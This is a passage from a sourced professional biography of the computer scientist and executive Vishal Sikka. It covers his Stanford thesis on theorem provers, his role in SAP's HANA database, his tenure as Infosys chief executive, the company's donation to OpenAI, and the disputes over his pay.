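# Vishal Sikka: a professional biography

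## Doctorate at Stanford and first companies, to 2002

Vishal Sikka (born 1967) is an Indian-born American computer scientist and software executive. He earned a doctorate in artificial intelligence at Stanford University in the mid-1990s and worked at small software companies before moving to large ones. According to Oracle's director biography, *Vishal Sikka*, he worked at the German software maker SAP from 2002 to 2014, serving on its executive board from 2010, and was chief executive of the Indian company Infosys from 2014 to 2017. He founded two AI companies, Vianai Systems in 2019 and Hang Ten Systems in 2026.

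SAP sells enterprise software, the programs large organisations use for accounting, purchasing, payroll and production. Infosys sells IT services. Its staff build, adapt and maintain software for other companies, which usually pay for the staff's time. Much of this work is needed because enterprise software rarely fits a customer as delivered. Mayfield, the venture capital firm that led Hang Ten's seed round, describes decades of configuring, customising and integrating off-the-shelf products.

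### Baroda, Syracuse and Stanford

Sikka began a computer engineering degree at Maharaja Sayajirao University in Baroda, now Vadodara, in western India. He left before finishing it and took a bachelor's degree in computer science at Syracuse University in New York State. The newspaper Business Standard reports that he graduated from the Baroda university, but its alumni profile, *Shri Vishal Sikka*, says he left for Syracuse without finishing his degree. The profile is probably right, because a university has little reason to deny that a well-known person graduated from it.

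Sikka's interest in AI began earlier, he told Menon (2023) in an interview. At 17 or 18 he came across a book with essays by Marvin Minsky of MIT, a founder of the field, and by Ed Feigenbaum and Joseph Weizenbaum. Weizenbaum's 1960s chatbot, ELIZA, fascinated him. While still at school in India, he wrote to Minsky, who replied. Sikka later published an essay in the magazine *Computers Today*, and while at Syracuse he spent time at MIT, where he took Minsky's classes and got to know some of Minsky's students, including Danny Hillis. Minsky then wrote his recommendation letter for Stanford, Sikka told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's journal, while he was running Infosys. All of this rests on Sikka's own account, given decades afterwards. Later biographies repeat the story of the letter without adding evidence.

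He reached Stanford during the "AI winter", when, as he remembers it, people did not want to be associated with the subject. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", was one of his teachers. *Vishal Sikka*, a biography from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, also lists McCarthy as head of his qualifying committee, which decides whether a student may go on to a thesis. In a social media post, Sikka (2025) recalled "being grilled by John McCarthy" over his line of study.

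Sikka's supervisor was Michael Genesereth rather than McCarthy. Genesereth led the Logic Group in Stanford's computer science department. The group lists Sikka among Genesereth's doctoral students, along with Stuart Russell, who finished in 1986 and later co-wrote a leading AI textbook.

Sikka recalls asking his adviser what to work on. The adviser said he had no idea. Sikka was to find a problem, and the faculty would judge first whether it was good enough and then whether his solution was. Sikka told Knowledge at Wharton that this put him "into a tailspin", since he had grown up doing what he was told. He took the question to others. McCarthy held that articulating a problem is half the solution. Robert Floyd, another Turing Award winner on the faculty, disagreed, and said that he framed a problem, solved it, reframed it and solved it again until he could no longer improve the result. Although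 Sikka's doctorate was in logic, he also recalls spending a summer at Intel working on neural networks, now the dominant approach in AI, for the company's manufacturing process.

Stanford's records give two dates for Sikka's doctorate. The Logic Group lists it under 1996, while the HAI biography has "PhD '97". They may both be right, because American universities often count graduating classes by academic year. Sikka could have filed his thesis in autumn 1996 and belonged to the class of 1997, though this is a guess. For the thesis, 1996 is the better date because it comes from his supervisor's group, which also gives the exact title. Sikka's *Integrating Specialized Procedures in Proof Systems* (1994) is a conference abstract with almost the same title, from when the research was still under way.

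### The thesis

*Integrating Specialized Procedures into Proof Systems* is about theorem provers, programs that use formal logic to derive conclusions from stated facts and rules. (Knowledge at Wharton's transcript has Sikka calling his field "Turing-proving", almost certainly a mishearing of "theorem proving".) The user supplies the facts, the rules and a statement to prove. In resolution, the method that Alan Robinson introduced in the 1960s, the program adds the negation of that statement to the facts and repeatedly combines sentences into new ones. If it reaches a contradiction, the negation cannot be true, so the statement follows.

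The same search works for family trees, electrical circuits or numbers, because it uses only the form of the sentences. That generality also makes it slow at arithmetic. Take, as an illustration that does not come from the thesis, the task of proving that 2 + 3 < 7. Logicians often write whole numbers with a zero and a symbol *s* for "the number after", so that 2 is s(s(0)). Four axioms then suffice:

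| Axiom | Times used | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| x + s(y) = s(x + y) | 3 | turns 2 + 3 into s(s(s(2 + 0))) |
| x + 0 = x | 1 | turns 2 + 0 into 2, so that the sum is 5 |
| if x < y, then s(x) < s(y) | 5 | reduces 5 < 7 to 0 < 2 |
| 0 < s(y) | 1 | settles 0 < 2 |

That makes ten steps. Proving 200 + 300 < 700 the same way takes 802. The program also has to find these steps among many others that the rules allow. For instance, it can apply x + 0 = x from right to left and turn 2 into 2 + 0, then into 2 + 0 + 0, and so on for ever. An arithmetic routine needs only one call, which adds 2 and 3, compares the sum with 7 and returns "true".

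Researchers had disagreed about how to deal with this fact since the field began. Shankar's *Little Engines of Proof* (2002) describes one school that followed Robinson's uniform search and another, dating back to Hao Wang, that argued for combining procedures suited to particular problems. By the time Sikka took up the subject, researchers already had ways to combine elements of both.

The simplest is attachment. A programmer links a symbol such as + to a piece of code, and when the prover reaches 2 + 3, it runs the code and continues with 5. *A Guide to SNARK*, a tutorial for one theorem prover, has a section on the technique. *Automatically Generating Universal Attachments Through Compilation* (Myers, 1990) uses a broader version that links logical expressions to many kinds of outside data structures and programs. It shows how to generate new programs and links from existing ones.

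Stickel (1985), in *Automated Deduction By Theory Resolution*, had taken a more ambitious approach, building a whole subject, such as the ordering of numbers, into the inference rule. The prover then doesn't have to work through that subject's axioms one by one, which can greatly shorten proofs and reduce the search. In the "partial" form of theory resolution, the procedure that handles the subject can also return a conditional answer. For example, if the facts include a < b and the denial of a < c, adding b < c would produce a contradiction. The procedure therefore returns b < c as a condition, which the prover then tries to prove.

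Sikka objected that the existing methods lacked flexibility and generality. He proposed describing a procedure to the prover instead of building it in. The description is an axiom, stored with the prover's other facts. In the arithmetic example (again an illustration, in plain English), it might read: "if a and b are numerals, running ADD on a and b returns the numeral for a + b". The prover matches 2 + 3 against a + b, checks that 2 and 3 are numerals, runs ADD and replaces the sum with 5. A user can add a routine for dates or distances by writing another such axiom, without changing the prover's code.

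First-order logic (FOL), the standard language of theorem provers, cannot describe running a program, so Sikka extended it and named the result C-FOL. C-FOL changes the syntax so that sentences can mention procedures, the semantics so that those sentences have a definite meaning, and the inference machinery so that the prover can act on them. Sikka showed that C-FOL extends the attachment methods and is as general as some kinds of theory resolution, including a partial one. He also showed that it could perform the same types of reasoning as two well-known AI systems that researchers regard as instances of theory resolution.

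A theorem prover that calls outside code can make errors that a pure one cannot. The basic requirement is soundness, meaning that whatever the combined system proves must follow from the facts. This requires the outside routine to agree with the axioms on every input it receives, and the translation between logical symbols and machine numbers to be accurate in both directions. For example, an addition routine that stores numbers in eight bits wraps around at 256 and computes 200 + 100 as 44, so the prover would accept that 200 + 100 < 50. One such error is enough to make all the system's proofs unreliable, because in classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction.

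Completeness, conversely, requires that the system can still prove everything that does follow. To show that x + 3 < x + 7 for every x, for example, the prover must fall back on its axioms or a more capable procedure, because x is not a numeral and ADD cannot compute the sums. The thesis contains soundness and completeness results for C-FOL, and some results on control, which includes deciding when to call a procedure and when to keep searching.

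These conditions are hard to meet in practice. In *Integrating external deduction tools with ACL2*, Kaufmann, Moore and colleagues (2009) had to specify precisely what an outside tool must satisfy before ACL2, a prover for industrial-scale work, could safely use its answers. ACL2's features for organising large proofs made the interface difficult. Lean, a widely used proof system, limits the damage from faulty procedures differently. *From Decision Procedures to Proof Automation in Lean* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean has a small trusted kernel and that other programs can check its proofs independently. A faulty procedure may then fail to find a proof, but the kernel should reject a false one.

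The HAI biography describes the thesis as addressing "a foundational problem in AI that remains a weakness". Sikka was not the only one working on the problem. Pogosyants (1994), in *Incorporating Specialized Theories into a General Purpose Theorem Prover*, a master's thesis at MIT, also addressed it and showed that procedures for specialised theories can reduce the guidance a prover needs from its user. Sikka's abstract lists formal results and comparisons with earlier methods but gives no timings, so he could claim that his way of connecting procedures to a prover was more general and flexible, not that it was faster. As for whether the weakness remains, de Moura gave his lecture on such procedures in a regular Stanford course on automated reasoning, so the idea has become ordinary teaching material, at least within theorem proving.

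### Xerox, iBrain, Bodha and Peregrine

After leaving Stanford, Sikka did research at Xerox's laboratories in Palo Alto, briefly according to the Baroda profile. A short World Economic Forum biography lists artificial intelligence, intelligent systems, programming languages and information management as his research subjects at Stanford and Xerox, but doesn't specify which he worked on at each. None of the biographies gives dates, a job title or a project for his time at Xerox.

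He then founded iBrain, according to the Baroda profile, whose wording recurs in other biographies of him. The company competed with Business Objects, a maker of business intelligence software (programs that turn a firm's stored data into reports and analyses), and PatternRX bought it. But other sources credit the same company to another entrepreneur, Vijay Sikka. According to RingCentral's *Vijay Sikka*, he founded IBrain Software in 1996 and ran it until Entigen Corporation bought it in 1998. Coruzant, a technology site, gives the same dates and buyer, and lists Informatica and Cognos as the competitors.

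The buyer cannot have been called Entigen in 1998. BioCentury's *eBioinformatics, Empatheon Inc. deal* (2000) reported the merger that created Entigen, which took place in December 2000. PatternRX may have been one of Entigen's predecessors, which would reconcile the two versions of the sale, but this is conjecture. Sikka Software's *iBrain Decision Software* describes a subsidiary of that name, formed in 1996, which has done development and testing in India under the parent company's direction since 1999. Sikka Software is Vijay Sikka's present company, and he and Vishal may well have started iBrain together. The lists of competitors at least agree that the product was for analysing business data. The evidence for Vishal Sikka's role as founder comes from biographies of him, not from company records of the 1990s.

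Bodha, or Bodha.com, was his other start-up. According to the Baroda profile, its product was technology for "non-invasive, service-based integration of enterprise applications and information". Large companies run many programs that were not designed to work together, such as those for orders, warehouses and accounts. "Non-invasive" integration connects these programs without rewriting them, and "service-based" means giving each a standard interface through which other programs can get data from it or have it carry out a task. In the autumn of 1999 Sikka gave a seminar at Stanford on this kind of work, titled "Information Integration for e-Commerce".

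The subject was close to research at Stanford, whose publication list for Genesereth includes several papers from 1997 on combining information from separate sources, among them one on a tool named Infomaster. It also resembles the thesis, in which a general system uses outside procedures without having to absorb them, though this comparison is an inference from the two descriptions and Sikka is not known to have made it. YesPress' *Vijay Sikka* lists Vijay Sikka as a co-founder of Bodha. The profile is promotional and weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with his involvement in iBrain.

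Peregrine Systems, a software company in San Diego, bought Bodha, and Sikka joined Peregrine as an area vice-president for platform technologies, responsible for application development, integration technology and architecture. Peregrine was moving into the same market at about that time. eWeek's *Peregrine Rolls Out EAI Suite* reported on its products for connecting a company's internal applications, which competed with those of established specialists such as webMethods and Tibco. Peregrine already ran a procurement network with about 40,000 connections and some 7 million transactions a week. It is unclear whether Bodha's technology went into the new suite, and the biographies do not give the date or price of the acquisition.

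Sikka joined Peregrine at a bad time. In its *Complaint* against the company, the SEC, the US securities regulator, alleged a "massive financial fraud" that inflated revenue and the share price, with false financial statements for 11 consecutive quarters from April 1999 to December 2001. Sikka worked in technology, and no biography of him connects him with the accounting. He left for SAP in 2002.

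## SAP and the HANA database, 2002–2014

### From special projects to the executive board

Sikka joined SAP in 2002 to head its Advanced Technology Group, which ran projects the company considered strategic. He worked from Palo Alto, far from the headquarters in Walldorf, Germany. According to SearchSAP's *SAP CTO Sikka* (2009), he worked closely with Hasso Plattner, who co-founded SAP in 1972 and had for years been its unofficial chief technology officer.

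Sikka then became chief software architect, responsible for the structure of SAP's products and for the product roadmap. By September 2006 he was also chief technology officer of one division, the products and technology group. Its president, Shai Agassi, was a possible successor to SAP's chief executive, Henning Kagermann, but the company chose to keep Kagermann until at least 2009. Agassi resigned on 1 April 2007.

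That same month SAP created the post of chief technology officer for the whole company and gave it to Sikka, but it did not announce the appointment until 30 May. According to SAP (2007), he would lead technology and architecture strategy across all products, work on emerging technologies and help direct long-term research. He reported to Kagermann. A spokesman, Frank Hartmann, told Channel Daily News that SAP needed someone to coordinate several changes at once. It was trying to win mid-sized customers, preparing on-demand software, and extending NetWeaver, its platform for connecting applications through standard services (the kind of work Bodha had done).

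Outsiders saw Agassi's exit as the other reason for the appointment. An analyst at the research firm IDC saw "a hole there" after he left, and eWeek's *SAP Hires New CTO, Forms Office for the Position* (2007) likened the new job to Agassi's old one. Hartmann replied that Sikka was not a replacement, because several executives had divided Agassi's duties, but he conceded some overlap. Channel Daily News found Sikka's new duties little different from those of the chief architect, so the promotion seems to have changed his authority more than his work.

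Large German companies have an executive board, which manages the company, and a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the executive board. In February 2010 SAP's supervisory board, chaired by Plattner, agreed with the chief executive, Léo Apotheker, not to extend his contract, and Apotheker resigned at once. SAP named Bill McDermott and Jim Hagemann Snabe joint chief executives and added Sikka to the executive board (SAP, 2010). In the same announcement, SAP said that Plattner would continue to advise the new leaders on technology and product development, so the chairman was actively involved in Sikka's field.

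His role grew again in May 2013, when SAP merged its development teams into one organisation under him (SAP, 2013). By the time he left, he was responsible for developing and delivering every SAP product, according to the company biography quoted in *SAP's Sikka steps down, company reshuffles executive board* (2014). destinationCRM's *SAP's Vishal Sikka Resigns; Leaves Company at a Crossroads* also credits him with overseeing four large acquisitions, including that of Business Objects, iBrain's old competitor.

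### How HANA works

For most of its history, SAP sold programs that ran on other companies' databases, often Oracle's. Its customers typically recorded transactions such as orders and payments in one database and copied them to a second, the data warehouse, for analysis. This kept large reports from slowing down order entry, but the reports were only as current as the last copy.

Transaction processing and analysis suit different storage layouts. A clerk who opens an order needs every field of one record, so a transaction database usually stores each record together as a row. An analyst who wants total sales by country needs only two fields, but from every record. HANA stores most large tables by column, with all the countries together and all the amounts together, and keeps its working data in main memory, which is much faster than disk.

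A table of 100 million sales, each with 20 fields of 8 bytes, occupies 16 GB. To total sales by country, a database that scans the table by row must read all of it, while one that stores columns reads only the country and amount columns, which occupy 1.6 GB.

Dictionary compression reduces this further. The database lists each distinct country once, gives it a number and stores the number in place of the name. One-byte codes can represent up to 256 countries, so the country column shrinks from 800 MB to 100 MB, plus a dictionary of a few kilobytes. If the amounts have at most a million distinct values, they fit into 20-bit codes, and that column shrinks to 250 MB, plus an 8 MB dictionary. The times in this table are illustrations, not measurements of HANA, and assume round speeds of 0.1 GB a second for a disk and 10 GB a second for memory.

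| Layout | Data read | Time from disk | Time from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| By row | 16 GB | 160 s | 1.6 s |
| By column | 1.6 GB | 16 s | 0.16 s |
| By column, country compressed | 0.9 GB | 9 s | 0.09 s |
| By column, both fields compressed | 0.36 GB | 3.6 s | 0.04 s |

The codes also speed up the adding. The program can keep a list of running totals, one per country, and use each row's code to locate the right total in the list, without comparing names. But this compression saves space only where values repeat. Every row has a different invoice number, so 100 million of them would need 27-bit codes (about 340 MB) and an 800 MB dictionary, which together take more space than the original column.

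The designers of a conventional database would usually store the totals for such a question in advance and update them with each sale, so that the database rarely has to scan the whole table. This makes the report fast, but each sale requires extra writing, and nobody can get a total that the designers did not foresee. A database that can add up 100 million sales in a fraction of a second does not need to store totals.

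Writing data is the weak point of this design. A new sale adds one value to each of 20 columns, and compressed columns are awkward to change. If the dictionary is in alphabetical order, the first sale to Belgium adds an entry between Austria and Brazil. Brazil and every country after it then need new codes, and the database may have to rewrite most of the column to record one sale.

HANA avoids this by putting new records in a second, uncompressed area of each column table, the delta store. SAP designed it for fast writing, as its training page *In-Memory Computing* explains. A query reads both areas and combines the results. If 100,000 sales have arrived since morning, the delta store holds 16 MB, which adds almost nothing to the query time. From time to time, HANA merges the two areas, building new dictionaries, recoding the columns and starting again with an empty delta store. To change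 an existing record, HANA marks the old version as obsolete and adds a new one to the delta store.

HANA still needs disks because memory loses its contents when the power fails. It writes a log of changes and regular copies of its data to permanent storage, from which it can rebuild what was in memory. Disk is also far cheaper than memory, and companies seldom consult most of their old records. Because HANA handles both transactions and analysis, many analytical queries arriving together can use so much of the machine that transactions slow down badly, unless the queries are limited.

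SAP first designed HANA for analysis, according to May, Böhm and Lehner (2017) in *SAP HANA*. Its success led the company to rework the design for transactions, mainly so that it could run the Business Suite, SAP's main package of enterprise software. Sikka, Färber and colleagues (2013), in a short paper also called *SAP HANA*, proposed going further and developing the database into a platform for whole applications. Part of this involves running calculations inside the database. HANA has built-in routines for depreciation and moving averages, for example, so a program can request the result without first fetching millions of records.

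### Who created HANA

Press reports often credited Sikka with HANA. CRN's *SAP Development Executive Unexpectedly Steps Down* called him the executive behind its development, and Business Standard's *SAP's Vishal Sikka resigns for personal reasons* (2014) called him its "visionary". He was certainly interested in database design by September 2006, when he spoke at VLDB, a leading database conference. The abstract of his talk, *Next Generation Data Management in Enterprise Application Platforms*, argues that databases had failed to keep up with business applications and could become significantly more efficient by making better use of main memory. SAP's *Vishal Sikka on HANA* (2013), a summary of a post on his blog, dates the first experimental in-memory project to 2002, the year he arrived, and the official project to 2009.

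The 2006 abstract describes the "failings of a single overarching DBMS architecture" (a DBMS is a database management system) and proposes managing data differently for different uses. HANA's main selling point, by contrast, was that one database could serve both transactions and analysis. The two positions are not complete opposites, since HANA has separate row, column and delta stores, but the idea of a single system can be traced more clearly to Plattner.

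Plattner recalls that HANA began when he sat in the shade with a bottle of wine and blank paper and asked himself how he would build a new business system from nothing. He took his notes to a group of PhDs. The radical part, he says in SAP's *Hasso Plattner on HANA, Change and Rock Stardom* (2014), was to "never store data twice", which rules out both copying data to a warehouse and storing totals. He began looking at in-memory computing in 2006 and presented a prototype in 2007, according to Digital News Asia's *In HANA and Gen-Y, SAP doth trust*. In 2009 he published a paper that proposed using one in-memory column database for both transactions and analysis.

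Students built the prototype in a converted railway building outside Berlin. Plattner went around SAP's own research department to recruit them, according to the Wall Street Journal's history, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *HANA Chairman at the Center of SAP Oracle Rivalry* (2012). The Hasso Plattner Foundation also traces HANA to research at the Hasso Plattner Institute. Much of this story comes from Plattner or organisations he founded, but Sikka supported it at the time, calling the design "Hasso's New Architecture" in an October 2008 blog post. That phrase is one of several explanations of the name HANA.

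The student prototype was far from a database that could run a multinational company, but SAP already owned working in-memory software. Sang Kyun Cha, a professor at Seoul National University with a Stanford doctorate, had founded Transact In Memory to sell a database named P\*TIME. SAP bought the company in late 2005, before Plattner's project began. According to the Singapore FinTech Festival's speaker biography, *Sang Kyun Cha*, he then led SAP's "secret research" toward HANA and served until early 2014 as one of its two founding chief architects. Such biographies tend to flatter, but SAP itself describes its Seoul laboratory as a cornerstone of HANA's development since 2005.

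Some claims about Cha are exaggerated. Asia Business Daily's *SAP Rises to a Market Cap of 213 Trillion Won with HANA* (2023) says he developed the world's first in-memory database, which cannot be right if his own earlier product was one. The same admiring profile says he survived an attempt inside SAP to oust him and, in 2008, persuaded Samsung to supply unreleased high-density memory, which helped the project win company-wide support. Database of Databases, a reference site, says SAP used Cha's P\*TIME as HANA's transactional catalog system, a narrower role than designing the whole database.

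SAP's column storage also had a predecessor within the company, the TREX search engine, which stored data by column and powered an accelerator for data warehouse queries. When Plattner's 2009 paper appeared, *Hasso Plattner calls for in-memory OLTP column stores*, a post on the analyst blog DBMS2, presumed that his proposal resembled this existing product. E3 Magazine, a trade publication for SAP customers, complains that neither SAP nor Plattner's institute has published a complete account of HANA's origins, so outsiders cannot say exactly where each part came from.

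Plattner has the best claim to the idea of one in-memory database for everything, and the Seoul and TREX teams supplied technology that existed before his prototype. On this evidence, Sikka did not invent HANA but was probably the executive who turned it into a product. He was chief technology officer when SAP made the project official in 2009 and sat on the executive board when the first version shipped in November 2010. He then spent years persuading customers and investors that it mattered. His contribution to the design is harder to determine, because he and Plattner had worked together since 2002 and either could have influenced the other.

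### Sales and criticism

*Meet Hana, she's SAP's new goldmine* (Lev-Ram, 2013) reported that HANA brought in €392 million in 2012 and that SAP expected more than €700 million in 2013. McDermott presented the fourth quarter, which brought in about half of the 2012 total, as a sign of acceleration, though business software companies often close many of their deals at the end of the year. Lev-Ram called HANA the fastest-growing product in SAP's history, but the 2013 forecast was only about 4% of the company's €16.8 billion revenue that year. Plattner predicted that HANA would "someday soon" make up at least 20% of revenue.

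By May 2014, SAP counted more than 3,200 customers for HANA, which had gone on the market in June 2011. Close to 1,000 of them had taken the Business Suite on HANA, which suggests that most used the database for analysis or other purposes and still ran their core transactions elsewhere. Some customers in both counts may not yet have been using the software daily.

Oracle had the most to lose, because every SAP customer that moved to HANA could stop paying for an Oracle database. Its chief executive, Larry Ellison, suggested in 2012 that Plattner must be on drugs to think he could compete, and said that Oracle had worked on in-memory technology for a decade. "I never took drugs in my life," Plattner told Lev-Ram. Ellison had a point about the technology, since in-memory databases were not new, but the age of the technique did not show that SAP's combination of transactions and analysis would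 fail. (Sikka himself joined Oracle's board in 2019.)

Other sceptics doubted that SAP could adapt its own programs. At the launch of the Business Suite on HANA, Plattner recalled people saying that the company would never manage to rewrite 400 million lines of code. According to IT-Online, he answered that "if SAP can't do it, no-one can". The launch showed that SAP could do it, but customers still faced the expense, and they also had to adapt programs they had written themselves to get the full benefit.

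Complaints about reliability continued after Sikka left. At a meeting of German-speaking SAP users in Bonn, one customer reported three emergency patches within four months, according to E3 Magazine. The magazine also reports that analysts at Brightwork considered neither Plattner nor Sikka a proven database designer. That may be a fair description of Sikka, whose doctorate was in logic, but experienced database engineers helped to build HANA, so the criticism is weak evidence about the product. E3's claim that sales were "far below expectations" is hard to assess without figures.

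### The departure in May 2014

On Sunday 4 May 2014 SAP announced that Sikka was leaving the executive board "for personal reasons, effective immediately". In the announcement, *Executive Board Personnel Changes* (2014), Plattner thanked him and said they would remain friends. SAP's largest annual conference, Sapphire, was weeks away, and Sikka had regularly given a keynote there alongside Plattner. The consultant Frank Scavo told CIO in *SAP after Sikka* (2014) that the timing suggested neither side had planned the exit.

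Much of the speculation was that Sikka left because he was unlikely to become chief executive. Many people had seen him as a candidate, but in July 2013 SAP had announced that Snabe would step down the following May and that McDermott would probably continue alone, as DW reported in *Co-CEO Snabe steps down* (2013). Agassi's resignation in 2007 makes this explanation plausible, because he was also a technology chief and left after the top post was no longer open to him. But Sikka had known of the plan for more than nine months, so it does not explain why he left that weekend. CIO's version includes a more recent rebuff but gives no source for it.

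An unnamed source gave CIO another explanation, that Sikka had grown tired of trying to make all parts of SAP move at the speed he wanted. The article also lists bureaucracy and exhaustion as possible factors. *SAP Cloud Effort Pushes Forward Despite Exec Turnover, Official Says* (Burt, 2014) describes several other senior departures, from the cloud business, at around the same time, which could reflect a wider disagreement or just a reorganisation under McDermott.

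Bernd Leukert, who had overseen the Business Suite's move to HANA, took over development. Holger Mueller of Constellation Research expected no harm to HANA and hoped SAP would focus more on applications, which he thought mattered more to customers than the underlying platform. John Appleby, who ran the HANA practice at the consulting firm Bluefin Solutions, predicted more stability and less innovation, and said that SAP's developers were "devastated". Infosys named Sikka its next chief executive on 12 June, 39 days after the announcement, so he may already have been considering the job when he resigned.

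## Chief executive of Infosys, 2014–2017

### Why Infosys chose an outsider

Sikka succeeded S. D. Shibulal, one of the company's founders, as chief executive on 1 August 2014, as Infosys (2014) had announced in June. Founders had run Infosys since 1981, and Sikka was the first chief executive who was not one of them. According to Business Standard's *Vishal Sikka is Infy's first non-founder CEO*, the newspaper had reported on 5 May, a day after news of his exit from SAP, that Infosys was considering him.

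Four of Infosys's founders had already served as chief executive, leaving few others to appoint. N. R. Narayana Murthy, the best known of the four, had returned as executive chairman in 2013 at the board's request, after a year in which revenue grew by only 5.8%. He said growth then doubled to 11.6%, and he left after 15 months of a five-year term. But the board later said that Infosys was still lagging behind its industry when Sikka arrived.

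K. V. Kamath, the director who led the search, praised Sikka's combination of "technology prowess and business acumen". Murthy said that Sikka's record and "value system" made him "an ideal choice". Sikka told Nellis in *Moving Up the Labor Value Chain*, an interview from his first year, that what he found at the company was "extremely depressing".

### Renew, New and Culture

Sikka called his strategy "Renew, New and Culture". He wanted to renew the existing business through automation, add new services and software, and preserve the company's values while changing how its staff worked. In a December 2015 blog post, he wrote that he thought machines could largely take over running clients' computer systems, handling their back-office processes, and testing and maintaining their existing software, services that made up much of what Infosys sold.

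Automation is awkward for a company that bills for staff time. Suppose 100 engineers maintain a client's software and Infosys charges $50,000 a year for each, or $5 million in all. If automation lets 70 engineers do the same work, a client that pays by the hour pays $3.5 million. Under a fixed-price contract, Infosys still receives $5 million, and revenue per engineer rises to about $71,000, at least until the client negotiates a lower price. Either way, Infosys has to find new work for the other 30 engineers or employ fewer people.

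The "new" part of the strategy was meant to supply some of that work. Infosys trained staff in design thinking, a method of identifying a client's problem before deciding what to build. It asked every employee to look for innovations through a programme named Zero Distance, and used another, Zero Bench, to find useful work for those waiting between client projects. Infosys also built an AI platform, Nia. By August 2017 it had more than 160 "artificial intelligence scenarios" in use with over 70 clients, according to Infosys (2017). A scenario could be a large or small system, and the company did not say how much revenue they brought in.

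Sikka also bought software companies. In early 2015, Infosys paid $200 million for Panaya, whose tools help companies see what a change to their enterprise software will break. Panaya fitted the automation plan well because working out the effects of an upgrade by hand takes many hours of testing. Later that year, Infosys agreed to pay $120 million for Skava, which makes online shopping software for retailers.

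Sikka set targets for 2020 of $20 billion in annual revenue, a 30% operating margin and $80,000 in revenue per employee. Revenue per employee was a better test of his strategy than total revenue, which a services company can increase just by hiring, but the $20 billion target attracted the most attention.

### Results

The figures below come mainly from the board's statements on the day he resigned, which DeshGujarat's *Official press statements by Infosys on Vishal Sikka's resignation* (2017) reproduces in full. The starting headcount is from Infosys' (2014) results for the June 2014 quarter, and the annual margins follow from its *Form 20-F* (2017), the company's annual report to the US regulator. Fiscal years end in March.

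| Measure | At his start | At his exit |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the June quarter | $2.13 billion | $2.65 billion |
| Operating margin, last full fiscal year | 24.0% | 24.7% |
| Employees | 161,284 | about 198,000 |
| Staff turnover | 23.4% | 16.9% |
| Clients worth over $100 million | 12 | 18 |
| Large contracts won in a year | $1.9 billion (fiscal 2015) | $3.5 billion |

The clearest improvements were in staff turnover and large contracts. Revenue rose 24% in three years, but headcount rose about 23%. Annualized quarterly revenue per employee was roughly $52,800 when he started and $53,500 when he left. The board said revenue per employee had grown for six quarters in a row, so it had probably fallen before that. By this measure, automation had not yet allowed revenue to grow much faster than headcount. New services, which started from nothing in April 2015, supplied 8.3% of revenue,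 or about $220 million, by the last quarter.

The board also claimed that Infosys had moved from well behind its industry to the top quarter, and that its latest margin was higher than some competitors' for the first time in many years. The board didn't name the competitors or give their figures. Murthy replied that Infosys had not matched the 11.6% growth of his last year since. He was right, as the annual report implies growth of 5.6%, 9.1% and 7.4% in the next three fiscal years, although Shibulal was still in charge for the first four months of that period. Both claims could be true if the whole industry had slowed.

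Murthy's comparison of margins is less convincing. He said his return had raised the margin by two percentage points by the last quarter of fiscal 2014, but the full-year margin fell from 25.8% to 24.0%. It rose to 25.9% in fiscal 2015, mostly under Sikka, then slipped in each of the next two years.

The 2020 targets were out of reach by the time Sikka left. Infosys had revenue of $10.2 billion in fiscal 2017 and would have needed to grow by about 25% a year to reach $20 billion in fiscal 2020. It met the revenue target about six years late, reporting $20.2 billion in fiscal 2026. Its adjusted operating margin that year was 21%, further from the target than when Sikka left.

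Infosys doubled its number of shares twice between March 2014 and March 2016 by issuing free shares to its shareholders, so unadjusted share prices from the period show steep falls that cost shareholders nothing. The shares did lose value on the day Sikka resigned, and DW's *Vishal Sikka resigns as Infosys CEO after rift with founders* (2017) described them as having "plummeted".

### The donation to OpenAI

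OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research organisation. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) listed Infosys as one of nine donors, along with Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services. The nine had committed a total of $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny part in the next few years. OpenAI did not say how much each donor had committed. It also named Sikka as one of five advisers, with Pieter Abbeel, Yoshua Bengio, Alan Kay and Sergey Levine, but did not describe their duties.

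Sikka explained his reasons in the blog post, written the next day. Marvin Minsky, his old mentor, had recently lamented the lack of fundamental progress in AI, and Sikka saw OpenAI as a chance to "do something about it". Altman asked whether he would mind if the research was untethered and its results served humanity in general. Sikka answered that he would support it only on that condition. He thought corporate research teams suffered from constant pressure to be immediately relevant, and that people could trust complex systems only if they were free to study them. He also had a commercial reason, since AI would change the software Infosys built for clients and the way its 150,000 engineers worked.

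Some press accounts turned this donation into a $1 billion investment. A line beneath the headline of Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence is for all* read as if Infosys alone had committed the whole sum. Ten years later, Business Today's *Only if Narayan Murthy, Vishal Sikka were on same page* (2025) reported a wealth adviser's claim that the clash between Murthy and Sikka had led Infosys to abandon a $1 billion investment that could now be worth $45 billion. The Tribune repeated a version in which Infosys proposed the investment and later withdrew it, though it also reported Sikka's correction that the money was a donation.

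Infosys donated about $3 million to OpenAI, according to Business Today's *What did he see?* (2026), or 0.3% of the $1 billion joint pledge. A donation to a non-profit does not buy shares, so Infosys had no stake to keep or sell. A $1 billion donation from Infosys alone was implausible anyway, because it would have been about half of the company's net profit that year. Infosys may still have missed a chance to stay close to OpenAI and invest when that became possible, but this is a much weaker claim than the one in the headlines.

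### Pay and severance

The dispute with the founders began over Sikka's pay, which the board raised in early 2016 to as much as $11 million a year. R. Seshasayee, the chairman, defended the raise at a press conference on 13 February 2017. According to Infosys' *Transcript* (2017), the cash part had fallen from $5.08 million to $4 million, another $2 million depended on Sikka staying, and the rest depended on ambitious performance targets. Consultants had compared the package with those at similar companies, and more than 98% of the votes cast by shareholders were in favour.

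Critics also objected to his spending on travel and on an office in Palo Alto. Seshasayee answered that Sikka had travelled 50,000 to 60,000 km a month, 8% of it on chartered flights, and that Infosys had sublet much of the office space. A journalist asked whether the real conflict was with the founders' tradition of frugality. Seshasayee accepted that the culture had changed between generations but denied that the company's values had changed.

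The severance pay of Rajiv Bansal, the chief financial officer, did the board more damage. Bansal resigned in October 2015, and Infosys agreed to pay him 24 months' salary, 173.8 million rupees (about $2.6 million). After Murthy objected, the company stopped paying, having paid about 50 million rupees, and Bansal began arbitration to recover the rest, according to IIIT's *Ex-CFO Rajiv Bansal's severance payout*, a reposted news story.

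Murthy's best argument was that the board kept changing its explanation. In a speech to investors, printed in The News Minute's *Whatever I have stood for is in the interest of Infosys*, he listed what he had heard:

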